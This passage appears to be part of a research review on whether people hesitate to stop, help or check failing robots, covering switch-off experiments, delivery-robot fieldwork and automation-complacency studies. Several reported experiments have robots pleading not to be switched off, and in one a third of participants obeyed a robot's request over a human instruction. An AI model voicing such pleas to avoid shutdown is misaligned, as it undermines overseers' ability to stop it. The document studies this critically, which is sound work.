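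The number of burst balloons hints at an effect that the average might mask. If all the bursts happened in the 40 per cent of shared trials in which Cozmo did nothing, participants let about 36 per cent of the balloons in those trials burst, compared with 21 per cent when they played alone. This would mean that people did hold back for the robot, and that more balloons burst as a result when it failed to act. The same calculation for the pumps gives 14 per cent against 11. However, some of the balloons may have burst because Cozmo tapped too late, which would make the true gap smaller.

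In a third experiment, the researchers had 30 new people play with Cozmo on one day and with a person on another, and could analyse data from 26 of them. People's sense of control fell by similar amounts with both partners. This time they stopped the balloon slightly earlier when playing with Cozmo than when alone, at an average size of 3.33 against 3.42, while playing with a person made no difference to when they stopped. At face value, this goes against the claim that people wait longer. The researchers suggest that Cozmo reacted slowly because it received its commands over wi-fi, which may have prompted people to act before it did. If so, they were adjusting to the machine's actual performance. One might also expect people who rated Cozmo as more humanlike to feel less in control if anthropomorphism were behind the effect, but they did not.

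The problem in the experiment was also never with Cozmo itself, so the experiment is a better model of a supervisor who notices a problem and leaves it to a robot than of one who notices that the robot itself is failing.

### Switching off a robot

In several experiments, researchers have timed how long people take to turn a robot off, which is much closer to stopping a failing machine. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had 49 people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a tabletop robot with a movable cat-like face. The robot made either good or bad suggestions and was either polite or pushy about them. An experimenter then told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch it off with a dial. Participants had already been warned in the instructions that this would permanently erase the robot's memory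 and personality. In every condition the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial turned, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The researchers excluded 11 people because of technical and procedural problems. All 38 remaining participants switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it had been clever and polite, 17.7 seconds when it had been polite but useless, 15.3 seconds when it had been clever but pushy, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither clever nor polite. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all of this time was hesitation.

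The groups contained only eight or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care. They also used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, so it is circular to cite the same hesitation times as evidence that seeming alive causes hesitation. Showing that link would require an independent measure, such as asking people how alive they thought the robot was.

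The finding that people switched off the less competent robot sooner may be more relevant to failing machines, because a robot that makes useless suggestions resembles a malfunctioning one more than a clever robot does. If incompetence makes people less reluctant to switch a robot off, a visible failure might partly cancel any sympathy they felt for it while it was working. The experiment can't settle this, because the robot's bad suggestions were harmless and it never appeared to be struggling to make better ones.

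Since iCat begged in every condition, the study could not show what difference the begging made. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, varied whether the robot begged. Their participants spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the small humanoid robot Nao, which either chatted and joked or stuck to the task. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half the participants, Nao responded by pleading to stay on and saying it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the other 42.

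A robot's plea makes people slower to stop it, and sometimes prevents them from stopping it at all. The people who switched Nao off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. The researchers started timing when the objection ended, so the difference doesn't include time spent listening to it. The averages leave out the 13 people who never pressed the button.

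The cause of the hesitation is less clear. The researchers expected people who had chatted with Nao to hesitate longest, but they switched off the objecting robot after 6.2 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for people who had dealt only with its businesslike version. The researchers suggest that a sudden outburst of fear clashed with the impression the businesslike robot had given. If they are right, people spent much of the extra time puzzled. People who liked the robot more did not hesitate significantly longer, which is further evidence against affection as the explanation.

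Some of those who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they had been free to choose, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong. Fear of doing something wrong would also delay a supervisor who had no feelings about the machine. Nao was also awkward to switch off. Thirty-five people needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter, although their times were measured only up to the first attempt.

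Horstmann and colleagues let participants choose whether to turn the robot off, so leaving it on broke no rule. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes an experiment in which 106 participants were told at the start to turn the robot off when they finished working together, and the robot then asked them not to. A third of them left it on. This is close to the 30 per cent who left Nao on, and more surprising, because these people were disobeying an instruction. The experiment is less useful as a replication, because every participant heard the request and there was no silent robot for comparison.

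In the same study, people who had been in charge of the robot took less time than others to reject its request and more time to accept it. This is mildly reassuring about supervisors, who also have authority over the machine. However, people with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to leave it on, as were those who felt tense or uncomfortable about the request. The discomfort fits a reluctance that makes *c* larger.

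This reluctance may not require a face or a voice. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had been moving as if interested in the screws they were sorting. For half of the students, all of the arm's motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and most of this group described what they saw in terms of death. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inwards, and most said that it had gone to sleep. All 40 described the movement in human terms, but they did so after pressing the switch, and the study reports no hesitation times. It does show that shutting down a machine can be unpleasant to watch. Perhaps someone who has seen it once would be slower to do it again.

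People in these experiments also don't hesitate for long. Even in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), where the experimenter asked participants to hit a robot with a mallet, a much worse act than pressing a switch, most hesitated for less than 25 seconds before standing up to do it, and only three refused.

In all these studies the robot was working properly and its task was over, so leaving it on for another ten seconds did no harm, and *d* in the model was zero. People might act much faster if the robot were dragging a trolley into a patient's bed. The robots also expressed fear or reluctance, which is different from effort, since a robot can keep trying to climb a kerb without objecting to being switched off.

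A better test would have people watch a robot that is actually failing, with a loss that grows the longer the failure lasts. They would be able to switch the robot off but not help it. Half of them could see it vary its movements as if looking for a way out, and the other half could see it repeat one movement. The robot's chance of recovering on its own should be the same in both cases, and participants should also estimate that chance, as in the footage test suggested earlier.

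### Commitment as a reason to pay attention

John Michael, who worked on both snake-game studies, sees a use for the patience they found. *Feeling committed to a robot*, which he wrote with Powell, argues for deliberately designing robots that people feel committed to. Part of the argument is that people who don't know how a robot works may think it has broken down when it is only recalibrating, and so give up on it too soon. In the doorway example, suppose the supervisor believes that *h* is 0.02 when it is really 0.06. She presses the button at once and loses 10 units, when she would have lost only 8.3 on average by waiting for the robot to recover. If she saw the robot as trying, she might wait instead.

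They illustrate the point with a customer, Jack, who has asked a shop robot for a sweater. The staff have moved the sweaters along the shelf, so the robot has to search for them, but Jack can see where they are. If he feels committed to the robot, he may wait instead of going to another shop. That is good for the shop, but if the robot can respond, Jack could end the delay immediately by pointing to the sweaters. A designer should worry if his patience keeps him from speaking up.

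Powell and Michael also consider robots that perform well, which can cause automation complacency. They imagine a driver who switches on advanced cruise control during a long motorway journey and stops paying attention. If she felt committed to the task she shares with the car, she might stay alert enough to brake for a child in the road. On this view, the same sense of commitment that makes someone reluctant to stop a machine could also help her notice that it needs stopping. They present this as speculation and say they know of no research testing it directly in human-robot interaction.

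*Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception* (Chennells and Michael, 2018) offers a partial check from an experiment on cooperation between people. Participants repeatedly pressed one key to move a line across a screen, which became harder as they went on, and had one second to press another key whenever a coin appeared. They shared the proceeds with a partner who had supposedly done either an easy or a difficult task to unlock the round. Among the 27 people in the analysis, the typical round lasted 143.6 seconds when the partner's task was difficult and 126.3 seconds when it was easy. Participants also pressed the key more often and earned more points when the partner's task was difficult.

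But they didn't react to the coins any faster. The typical reaction time was 439 milliseconds after the difficult task and 446 after the easy one, a difference well within chance, and their reactions were no steadier. So a partner's effort made people continue longer without making them measurably more alert. The coins were easy to catch, though. Participants missed only 54 out of 5,412, which left almost no room for improvement, so the result isn't decisive against the vigilance argument. Watching for a rare fault over several hours is far more demanding, and commitment might help there.

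Powell and Michael also acknowledge that commitment to a robot could be dangerous. They mention an experiment in which people followed a robot during a fire evacuation even though they had just seen it make navigation errors, and they worry that rescuers or soldiers might put themselves at risk for a robot's sake. A supervisor who feels committed to a robot could be quicker to notice that it has halted but slower to shut it down. This would be an improvement only if noticing sooner saved more time than the delay in shutting it down added.

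## What do people nearby do when a robot fails in front of them?

A passer-by who sees a robot fail usually can't switch it off, but she can help it, watch it or walk on. Sympathy for the robot might make her wait so as not to interrupt it. But people also commonly help out of sympathy, so a sympathetic person may well act sooner than an indifferent one, though not necessarily in a way that does any good.

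### A robot that drops the shopping

In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019), 64 people each stood across a table from Baxter, a red industrial robot larger than most adults, while it tried to pack 11 grocery items. It packed eight correctly and failed with three. Participants could help with one of the failures. The robot's gripper closed just above a small cereal box, and on the next attempt it lifted the box about 10 centimetres and dropped it. The third attempt could succeed only if the participant had put the box in or under the gripper.

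The other two failures were more alarming. In one, the robot either threw a foam potato over the participant's left shoulder or waved a box close to them. In the other, it either crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the grocery bag off the table. Half of the participants saw the robot drop the cereal box before these two failures, and half saw it afterwards.

| Participants | Helped with the cereal box | Share |
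|---|---|---|
| Had seen no alarming failure yet | 26 of 32 | 81.3% |
| Had seen both alarming failures | 19 of 32 | 59.4% |
| – robot had crushed the crisps | 12 of 16 | 75.0% |
| – robot had pushed the bag off the table | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |
| Robot displayed a face | 24 of 32 | 75.0% |
| Robot's screen was blank | 21 of 32 | 65.6% |

The drop from 81.3 to 59.4 per cent is the study's main result, and it is only just statistically significant. The researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, which gave a *p*-value of 0.0497. Testing for a difference in either direction would double this to about 0.10. The difference between the crisps and the grocery bag was not significant.

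Fear could explain the drop, since 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away when the robot threw or waved something. But those who saw the cereal box last had also been standing there longer and had more reason to suspect that the failures were deliberate. Asked afterwards, 31 of the 64 did not believe that the failures were accidental, and another 16 were unsure. Many said they had thought the failures were part of the experiment. Someone who thinks a researcher is waiting to see what she'll do is in a very different position from someone who finds a robot stuck at a kerb. The experimenter had also told everyone that they were free to help, so participants did not have the doubt about permission that kept some people in Sydney from touching a stuck delivery robot.

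The face is the closest thing in this experiment to a test of sympathy. For half of the participants, Baxter's screen showed a happy face while the packing went well, a surprised and then a sad one when the robot dropped the cereal box, and an angry red one when it threw or waved something. If a sad face makes people want to help, more of these participants should have picked up the box. Slightly more did, but the difference was not significant. Because the groups were small, the result is compatible, by a rough calculation, with anything from the face lowering the share of people who helped by 13 percentage points to raising it by 32.

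The questionnaire results were different. All 32 people who saw the face said they had intervened to help the robot during the experiment, compared with 25 of the 32 who saw a blank screen, a significant difference. Morales and colleagues think some people were counting help they gave at other moments. The face might have led people to give this extra help, or to remember themselves as more helpful than they were.

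The face did affect how some people explained the failures. Eleven participants said the expressions had changed their view of the robot, and they had seen it as angry with them or sad that it was struggling. One thought the robot had dropped the cereal box by accident "since the robot looked sad", but that a later failure was not an accident, because the robot looked angry. The researchers had programmed both failures and chosen a face for each. This is good evidence for the struggle claim, at least in this participant's case, because a picture on a screen determined whether a programmed failure looked accidental.

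Of the 17 participants who said that the robot's failures had discouraged them from helping, 11 helped with the cereal box anyway. One of the 17 thought that the robot was "purposely doing wrong". This is also anthropomorphism, but it is unlikely to make anyone sympathetic. Another was wary of the robot's arms. A third had been "curious to observe" and said they had not treated the robot as though it wanted help. A curious observer like this can be slow to intervene without feeling sympathy for the robot or thinking that it is making an effort.

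Morales and colleagues recorded whether people helped but did not report how quickly, so the experiment cannot show whether people who saw a sad robot picked up the box sooner or later than the others.

### Hovering hands

*Helping or watching it happen* (2026) shows much more closely how people hesitate. Seventeen people each played eight games of noughts and crosses against Epi, a humanoid robot that marks its squares by placing balls on a grid. A hidden operator chose Epi's movements from a pre-recorded set, and a second researcher behind a curtain pushed out the balls. Epi has no sensors in its hands. When it failed to pick up a ball, it still moved its arm over the chosen square and opened its empty hand. The researchers selected 26 clips from the games and analysed them moment by moment.

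In one clip, Epi loses the ball and its hand ends up resting on it. The player reaches out, stops with his hand in mid-air and draws back slightly. He tells the researcher he thinks "he missed the ball" and asks, "Can I–?" The researcher replies that he can move it. Within half a second, the player is taking the ball from under Epi's hand, about nine and a half seconds after he first reached out. His quick response suggests that he had spent much of that time unsure whether he was allowed to help.

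Another player also reached out when Epi missed a ball, but her hand hovered while the researcher reached out from behind the curtain and fixed the problem. When Epi missed again, she sat still for almost six seconds and then asked the researcher, "should I help him?" The analysis suggests that by then she may have stopped treating Epi as a full participant in the game. She may also have been waiting for the researcher to step in again. Her use of "him" is therefore not enough to show that she saw Epi as a person in difficulty.

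A third player noticed that a ball lay slightly outside its square, with Epi's hand on top of it. She waited about 17 seconds for the hand to move, then nudged the ball into place within a second. This could have been courtesy towards an opponent whose turn was not over, or reluctance to touch a machine that might start moving, and both would look the same on video. Players generally avoided reaching into the shared space while Epi's hand was there, although one rolled a dropped ball underneath it as it moved.

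The most surprising response came after Epi missed the ball, moved its empty hand to a square, opened it and withdrew. One second later, without hesitation, the player put her own ball in the square farthest from her, where it would have stopped Epi from winning if the empty-handed move had counted. She had worked out where Epi's ball was supposed to go and played as if it were there. The intentional stance was useful here, because attributing a goal to Epi let her continue a game that the failure would otherwise have interrupted. But it also left the failure uncorrected, which hardly matters in noughts and crosses but would matter if a hospital robot reached towards a medicine tray with nothing in its gripper and a nurse took the movement for a delivery.

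Pauses raise a similar problem. For two-thirds of the players, the researchers programmed Epi to hold its hand above the grid for four or ten seconds before letting go of the ball. They note that a player could take this for thinking, as she would with a human opponent, and they expected the longer delay to seem more like an error. Sometimes Epi dropped the ball during the delay. Even a patient player would then have had a clear reason to stop waiting, because an opponent who was thinking would presumably have noticed that the ball was gone.

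Nobody interviewed the players, so these are interpretations of what they did. The researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a test of them. It took place in a laboratory, where players could not just walk away and knew that a researcher was close by and might deal with the problem. The clips show that people hesitate for several seconds even when the failure is obvious and the remedy is easy, but not that players who felt sorry for Epi hesitated longer than the others.

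### Delivery robots in the snow

People who encounter a failing robot on the street usually have no researcher to ask. In *With a Little Help of Humans*, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied people who came across Starship delivery robots in Tallinn, where the robots often got stuck in heavy snow. Dobrosovestnova's doctoral dissertation, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), describes the fieldwork in more detail. She watched the robots for one to two hours a day on four days in December 2021 and saw five acts of help. In three of them, passers-by freed a robot stuck in snow by clearing the snow with a foot or gently pushing the robot. In the other two, one person moved an electric scooter out of a robot's way and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing.

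The study also covered 194 social media posts. People called the robots "cute" and "little guy", and one scolded somebody for filming a "poor" robot instead of helping it. Dobrosovestnova and her co-authors suggest that the robots' perceived cuteness and helpfulness may have made people more willing to help. This is plausible, but the people who wrote affectionate posts may not have been the ones who cleared the snow. The study gives no figure for how many people walked past a stuck robot, so it cannot show how likely anyone was to help. In Sydney, Yu and colleagues were able to compare the acts of help with an estimate of the passing traffic.

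Some posts argued against helping. One said developers need to see where their robots fail so they can fix the problem, and others objected to doing unpaid work for a company. Another person always wanted to help a stuck robot but wondered whether it was like a young animal that people should leave alone because "the mummy robot will come to the rescue". This was obviously a joke, but it shows that comparing a robot to a living thing can also be a reason not to help.

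Dobrosovestnova later interviewed 15 passers-by, 12 in Tallinn and three in Cambridge, and six people at Tallinn shops and cafés that used the robots. When the robots were new, several passers-by had been afraid of breaking one or getting hurt. One woman saw robots trapped in snow but didn't dare to help, because she thought she might get an electric shock or set off an alarm as if she were stealing one. These fears faded as people got used to the robots. One interviewee thought that helping had become more common after the media reported on it.

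Most of the interviewees had helped a robot or said they would. They often compared the robots to children or pets, though they usually made clear that they knew the difference. But many of their reasons for helping had little to do with the robot's supposed feelings. A café worker compared helping a robot to helping someone who drops a bag in the street. A mother wanted to set a good example for her children, and others thought of the customer waiting for the delivery. Good manners and concern for other people could explain much of the help that observers might attribute to sympathy for the machine. However, all the interviewees had a positive view of the robots, so people who dislike them might give different reasons for helping or walking past.

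Dobrosovestnova also describes a clear case of hesitation. In August 2022, a robot got stuck at a busy crossing with one side hanging over the road and its wheels spinning. After about a minute, a young man on a bicycle stopped between the two carriageways. His light turned green, but he stayed there, looking worried, with one leg off the bike. Just as he was about to get off, the robot pulled itself onto the pavement, and he rode away.

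This fits the delay claim, since a concerned person watched a machine struggle and did nothing until it had recovered. But Dobrosovestnova read his hesitation as uncertainty about what he should do, and he was also in the middle of a busy road. She did not interview him, so we don't know whether he thought the robot was trying to get free or expected it to succeed. Waiting turned out well, but it would have been a poor choice if a car had come round the corner.

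### Ordinary stops

People usually react to delivery robots much less dramatically. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed about 12 hours of street life around Starship robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. Most people ignored the robots or quietly made room for them by walking in single file, squeezing past lamp posts or pulling a trolley out of the way.

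Some of these reactions are probably too quick to involve sympathy. In one recording, a robot brakes abruptly as it drives over markings on the ground, although nothing is in its way. A pedestrian close behind stops just in time and throws out an arm for balance. When the robot stops again at a crossing, the pedestrian walks off in another direction.

A window cleaner in the same recordings had more time to react. He paused his work to let a robot pass, but it seemed to slow down as it approached the narrow gap. He said "Come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. He spoke to the robot as if it were dawdling, so anthropomorphic language can go with impatience. Pelikan and colleagues point out that the kick could look like abuse to someone who had not seen him make room first. The robot may not have been failing, though, since its makers could have intended it to slow down for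 narrow gaps.

A passer-by may also have good reason to leave a stationary robot alone. In the recordings, wheelie bins stopped one robot several times, for between 30 seconds and more than a minute, and scaffolding held up another for about a minute. Someone who has often seen robots stop and then drive on can reasonably expect the next one to do the same. However, the researchers did not film the remote operators, who may have been behind some of the apparent self-recoveries. This makes little difference to a pedestrian as long as the robot gets going again, but it matters a great deal when estimating how often these robots recover on their own.

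### Does seeing others help create a duty to help?

If people learn from one another how to treat a stuck robot, a few helpful passers-by might make others quicker to help. Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues tested part of this idea online with 210 people in the United States (*Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, 2024). Participants watched videos of a simulated city in 2050, in which someone warned others about an approaching car, told them about a closed road or picked up misplaced rubbish. One group saw people helping people, another saw people helping robots, and a third saw robots helping people. Participants then imagined themselves in similar situations and rated how far they ought to help, on a scale from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) and 5 (encouraged) to 10 (required).

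| What participants had watched | Felt duty to help a robot | Felt duty to help a person |
|---|---|---|
| People helping people | 1.58 | 4.49 |
| People helping robots | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| Robots helping people | 4.31 | 4.51 |

Watching people help robots had little apparent effect on participants' sense of duty to help a robot. The difference between 1.58 and 2.23 could be due to chance. Watching robots help people had a much larger effect, and participants then felt almost as much duty to help a robot as to help a person. Chi and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, the idea that people feel they owe help to those who give it.

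This seems to conflict with the interviewee in Tallinn who thought news reports had made helping more common. But seeing someone push a robot out of the snow could make people more likely to help without making them feel obliged to. It shows them that the robot won't give them an electric shock and that nobody minds if they touch it, which may be enough for someone who already wants to help.

The study also found that people who attribute human qualities to robots are not always more inclined to think they should be helped. Before watching anyone help a robot, participants who found delivery robots more appealing as social partners felt more strongly that people should help them, but those who thought the robots were better at understanding and responding to people felt this less strongly. Passers-by may be more likely to help a robot they find sweet but helpless than one they think is clever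 enough to solve its own problems. These are only correlations, though, and people who know more about robots may differ from others in many ways.

None of the robots in the videos had broken down, and nobody in the study had to help one. A person can also feel a strong duty and still be slow to act on it, so the ratings are weak evidence about how long people take to intervene.

### When help makes things worse

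Some of the help people give delivery robots is useless or harmful. Starship's developers told Dobrosovestnova that a passer-by who lifts a robot back onto its path may leave it unable to determine its location, because its wheels have left the ground. When drivers stop to let a robot cross, both can end up waiting, because Starship programs its robots not to cross while their sensors detect headlights. Estonian law has required drivers to give way to the robots at crossings since 2017, so stopping isn't necessarily a sign of sympathy or politeness. But one interviewee had noticed drivers honking to tell a robot to go ahead, which might work on a hesitant pedestrian but doesn't change what the robot's sensors detect.

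People who help a failing robot can also put themselves in danger. Morales and colleagues were alarmed that about 60 per cent of the people who had seen Baxter throw or wave something at them later reached into its workspace to help with the cereal box. Baxter's arms are mechanically safe, but someone who knew nothing about the robot could not have known that, and other industrial robots have killed people who entered their workspaces. The participants may not have reached in out of sympathy. Some said they just wanted to get the task done, and at least one assumed that university research would be safe.

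These studies are better evidence that sympathy encourages people to help than that it delays them, although the evidence is mostly what people said about robots in general. When people visibly hesitated, fear of the robot and doubts about whether they were allowed to help explain their behaviour at least as well as sympathy does. No study tested whether people helped more or less quickly when they thought the robot was trying.

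A more serious gap is that no study included a robot that people should have left where it was. Suppose an operator has halted a delivery robot at the top of a steep street because its brakes have failed, and it looks stuck because its wheels are against the kerb. A well-meaning passer-by who pushed it free within five seconds would send it rolling down the hill, but would count as a quick and successful helper by the standards of all this research.

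## Do supervisors check a human-like machine less carefully?

Unlike passers-by, a supervisor shouldn't hesitate over whether she is allowed to intervene. But she can only stop a failure that she notices, and people are bad at noticing rare failures in machines that usually work. This is true even when the machine has no human features, so the question is whether a face, a name or a voice makes the problem worse.

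### Why people stop checking reliable machines

People watching for a rare event become more likely to miss it as time goes on. This decline in vigilance doesn't depend on automation and can affect someone watching a radar screen as much as someone watching a robot. Automation complacency, by contrast, comes from assuming that the system is working. A rest break might restore a supervisor's vigilance without changing that assumption.

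In their classic review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They also found that both experts and novices are prone to it, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A remote operator in Seoul who oversees more than 20 delivery robots seems to work under these conditions.

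The review also covers automation bias, which causes two kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. People may miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission), or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission). Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and teams are prone to it too.

Supervisors can miss a machine's faults without anthropomorphizing it, even while appearing to check for them. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a study of airline pilots in which most looked at the display showing the autopilot's current mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The pilots presumably didn't think of the display as human-like, but they still looked at it without taking in what it meant.

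People also check less when they have good reason to expect to find nothing. In another experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier research did not find this decline when the partner was moderately reliable, and that a poor partner could even make people try harder. Someone who reviews a software agent's work and finds nothing wrong for a month has the same reason to stop looking closely.

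If human-likeness makes supervisors check less carefully, they should miss more faults in a human-like machine than in an equally reliable machine without human features. Trust ratings can't settle this, because someone can say she trusts a robot and still check its work carefully.

### Feeling less responsible

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students collected parts from drawers with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins but supposedly could not pick anything up. Chip was a man for some students and, for the others, a robot that the same man secretly operated and spoke for from the next room. The robot had either a covering of angular metal or a face, a full head of hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap.

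| Chip's appearance | Student's felt responsibility (1 to 7) | Credit given to Chip (1 to 7) | Reliance on Chip (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.81 | 4.54 | 4.73 |
| Human-like robot | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.02 | 4.13 | 4.42 |

Students felt significantly less responsible for the task when they worked with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one. The difference was larger (4.62 against 5.24) among those who had read that the robot was their subordinate, the condition closest to a supervisor's position.

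This could be a first step towards complacency, but the other results don't fit that idea very well. If people hand over responsibility to whatever seems human, they should have handed over the most to the man, yet they felt slightly more responsible with him than with the human-like robot. Students who felt less responsible were also no more likely to rely on Chip (the correlation was −0.06).

The difference in reliance between the two robots could easily be due to chance. Hinds and colleagues measured whether students consulted Chip when something unexpected happened, such as a drawer containing too few parts of the right colour, not whether they checked the robot. In a staged misunderstanding, Chip sent the student to the wrong drawer. The researchers did not report how many students failed to notice, which would have been a good test of complacency.

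The clothes and face may also have made too little difference between the robots to test the effect well. In a pilot study, people rated the human-like robot only 3.69 out of 7 for human-likeness, compared with 2.90 for the machine-like one. Both robots spoke in a real man's voice, which probably made the machine-like one seem more human than it looked.

### A car called Iris and a robot called Tom

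*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) describes a later experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice. The voice gave much the same information that the experimenter gave the second group.

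People did not report significantly more trust in Iris than in the nameless self-driving car. But when another vehicle pulled out and hit them towards the end of the session, Iris's passengers stayed calmer than the nameless car's, on a combined measure of heart rate and how startled they looked on video (Cohen's *d* = 0.68). Waytz and colleagues treat this calm as a sign of trust. It may be, but a pleasant voice could calm people without changing what they think of the car's driving. On the same measure, people in the nameless self-driving car did not differ significantly from people driving themselves, which is odd if the measure captures trust in automation.

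The researchers asked people how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. They used the answers to measure anthropomorphism, and found that this measure statistically accounted for the car's effect on trust. But a person could rate a car highly on all four questions just because she thought it drove well. The analysis therefore comes close to showing only that people trust a car more if they think it drives well.

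The experiment was a weak test of complacency. Video recordings showed that people in both self-driving cars spent less than 3 per cent of the time looking away, so there was almost no inattention for Iris's voice to affect. Their attentiveness is unsurprising, because each drive lasted about six minutes and they had nothing else to do, whereas complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. The researchers also made the crash virtually unavoidable, so they couldn't test whether Iris's passengers would have been slower to take the wheel.

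Human features had the opposite effect on trust in an experiment with an industrial robot. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, Roesler and Onnasch (2020) had 44 people assemble imitation circuit boards from Lego bricks that a one-armed robot handed them in boxes. For half of the participants, the robot's screen showed moving eyes and the instructions introduced it as a colleague named Tom. For the rest, the screen showed the manufacturer's logo and the instructions described the robot as a tool.

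The robot supposedly checked the bricks before handing them over, but two of the 16 boxes contained a brick of the wrong colour. Some participants got a light grey brick instead of a dark grey one, a mistake that a person might make. Others got a pink one, a mistake they found harder to understand. Both mistakes lowered trust by similar amounts, whatever the robot looked like, although Roesler and Onnasch had expected the pink brick to damage trust more, especially in Tom.

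On average, participants rated Tom's reliability at 74 per cent and the tool's at 83 per cent, although the two robots behaved identically. Tom's name and cartoonish eyes lowered trust, but participants didn't rate Tom as significantly more human-like. The researchers suggest that the eyes may have looked out of place on a precision tool.

Roesler and Onnasch also timed how long people took to assemble and check each board, expecting those who trusted the robot more to check less. The results give a useful warning about trust ratings:

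| When measured | Trust in the robot | Seconds to assemble and check a board |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 73.9% | 17.7 |
| After eight correct boxes | 80.2% | 12.7 |
| After both wrong bricks | 73.3% | 12.1 |

Trust fell after the wrong bricks, but people did not slow down to check. People working with Tom took about as long as people working with the tool. People got faster, probably mostly through practice, and because the times include assembly, they could have checked more closely while building faster. The times also might not reflect a change in where people looked, since a robot's moving eyes might draw a worker's gaze away from the bricks without changing how long she takes. Counting how many people fitted the wrong brick would have been more informative, particularly for the light grey one.

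### What the averages show

Human-like features tend to raise trust, according to two meta-analyses summarised in *Talking body*, a study of how people perceive machines with human-like bodies and voices. One covered 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that these features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots, including trust. The other covered 108 samples with about 11,000 participants and also found a positive effect on trust, in this case for robots, chatbots and other AI in service roles.

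A smaller set of experiments in the systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* gave mixed results. Several found that human-like features had no effect, or had one only under certain conditions. In one experiment, presenting an adviser as human-like affected whether people took its advice, but this effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how competent the adviser seemed.

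Perceived competence may explain much of the effect. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people rated a robot as somewhat more competent when the researchers made it more human-like (an average of 3.79, up from 3.35). The more competent people thought the robot was, the more they expected to trust it, but its perceived human-likeness made no measurable difference. A meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, summarised in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, found that performance factors such as reliability and failure rate had the greatest influence on trust in robots.

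More trust is a problem only if a supervisor ends up trusting the machine more than it deserves. Someone who switches off a dependable robot every few minutes would do better to trust it more. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* argues that superficial human features don't help people match their trust to the machine's abilities. If a friendly face raises trust in good and bad robots alike, it will bring some people closer to the right level of checking and take others further from it. The averages in the meta-analyses can't show which happens more often.

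### Missed defects on circuit boards

Cymek and colleagues measured missed faults directly by having 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and for how long.

One group of students inspected boards alone. The other group received boards that Panda, an industrial robot arm, had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. Panda was also running while the first group worked, but those students believed it was inspecting different boards. The marks were correct for all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session, but Panda missed five of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

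Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, missing 15 per cent, while students working after Panda found 3.30, missing 34 per cent. Yet both groups uncovered around 90 per cent of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it, starting at about 19 seconds per board and speeding up to about 11. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students with a robot partner kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, much like the pilots.

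The evidence for this difference is weaker than the published *p*-value of 0.029 implies. The accompanying test statistic (*Z* = −1.83) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.07 in a test that allows for a difference in either direction. The students had also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, a "human–robot-collaboration study" or a "visual-inspection study", and the second title may have attracted people who were better at visual inspection. The researchers could not check this by comparing the groups before the robot started to miss defects, because one group had been looking at marked boards from the start.

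Even if the difference is real, it could have several causes. Cymek and colleagues were looking for social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. One might expect loafing if the students treated Panda as a teammate. But the students working with Panda said they felt as responsible and had tried as hard as those working alone, and the record of their searches shows no sign of reduced effort.

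In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, participants filled gift bags with cotton balls either alone or with a human or robot partner. Those with the robot tended to say that they had made less effort, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. This is the reverse of the other experiment, in which people's work suffered without any reported loafing. As with the gift bags, the people who felt slightly less in control beside the toy robot Cozmo did not stop the balloon measurably later.

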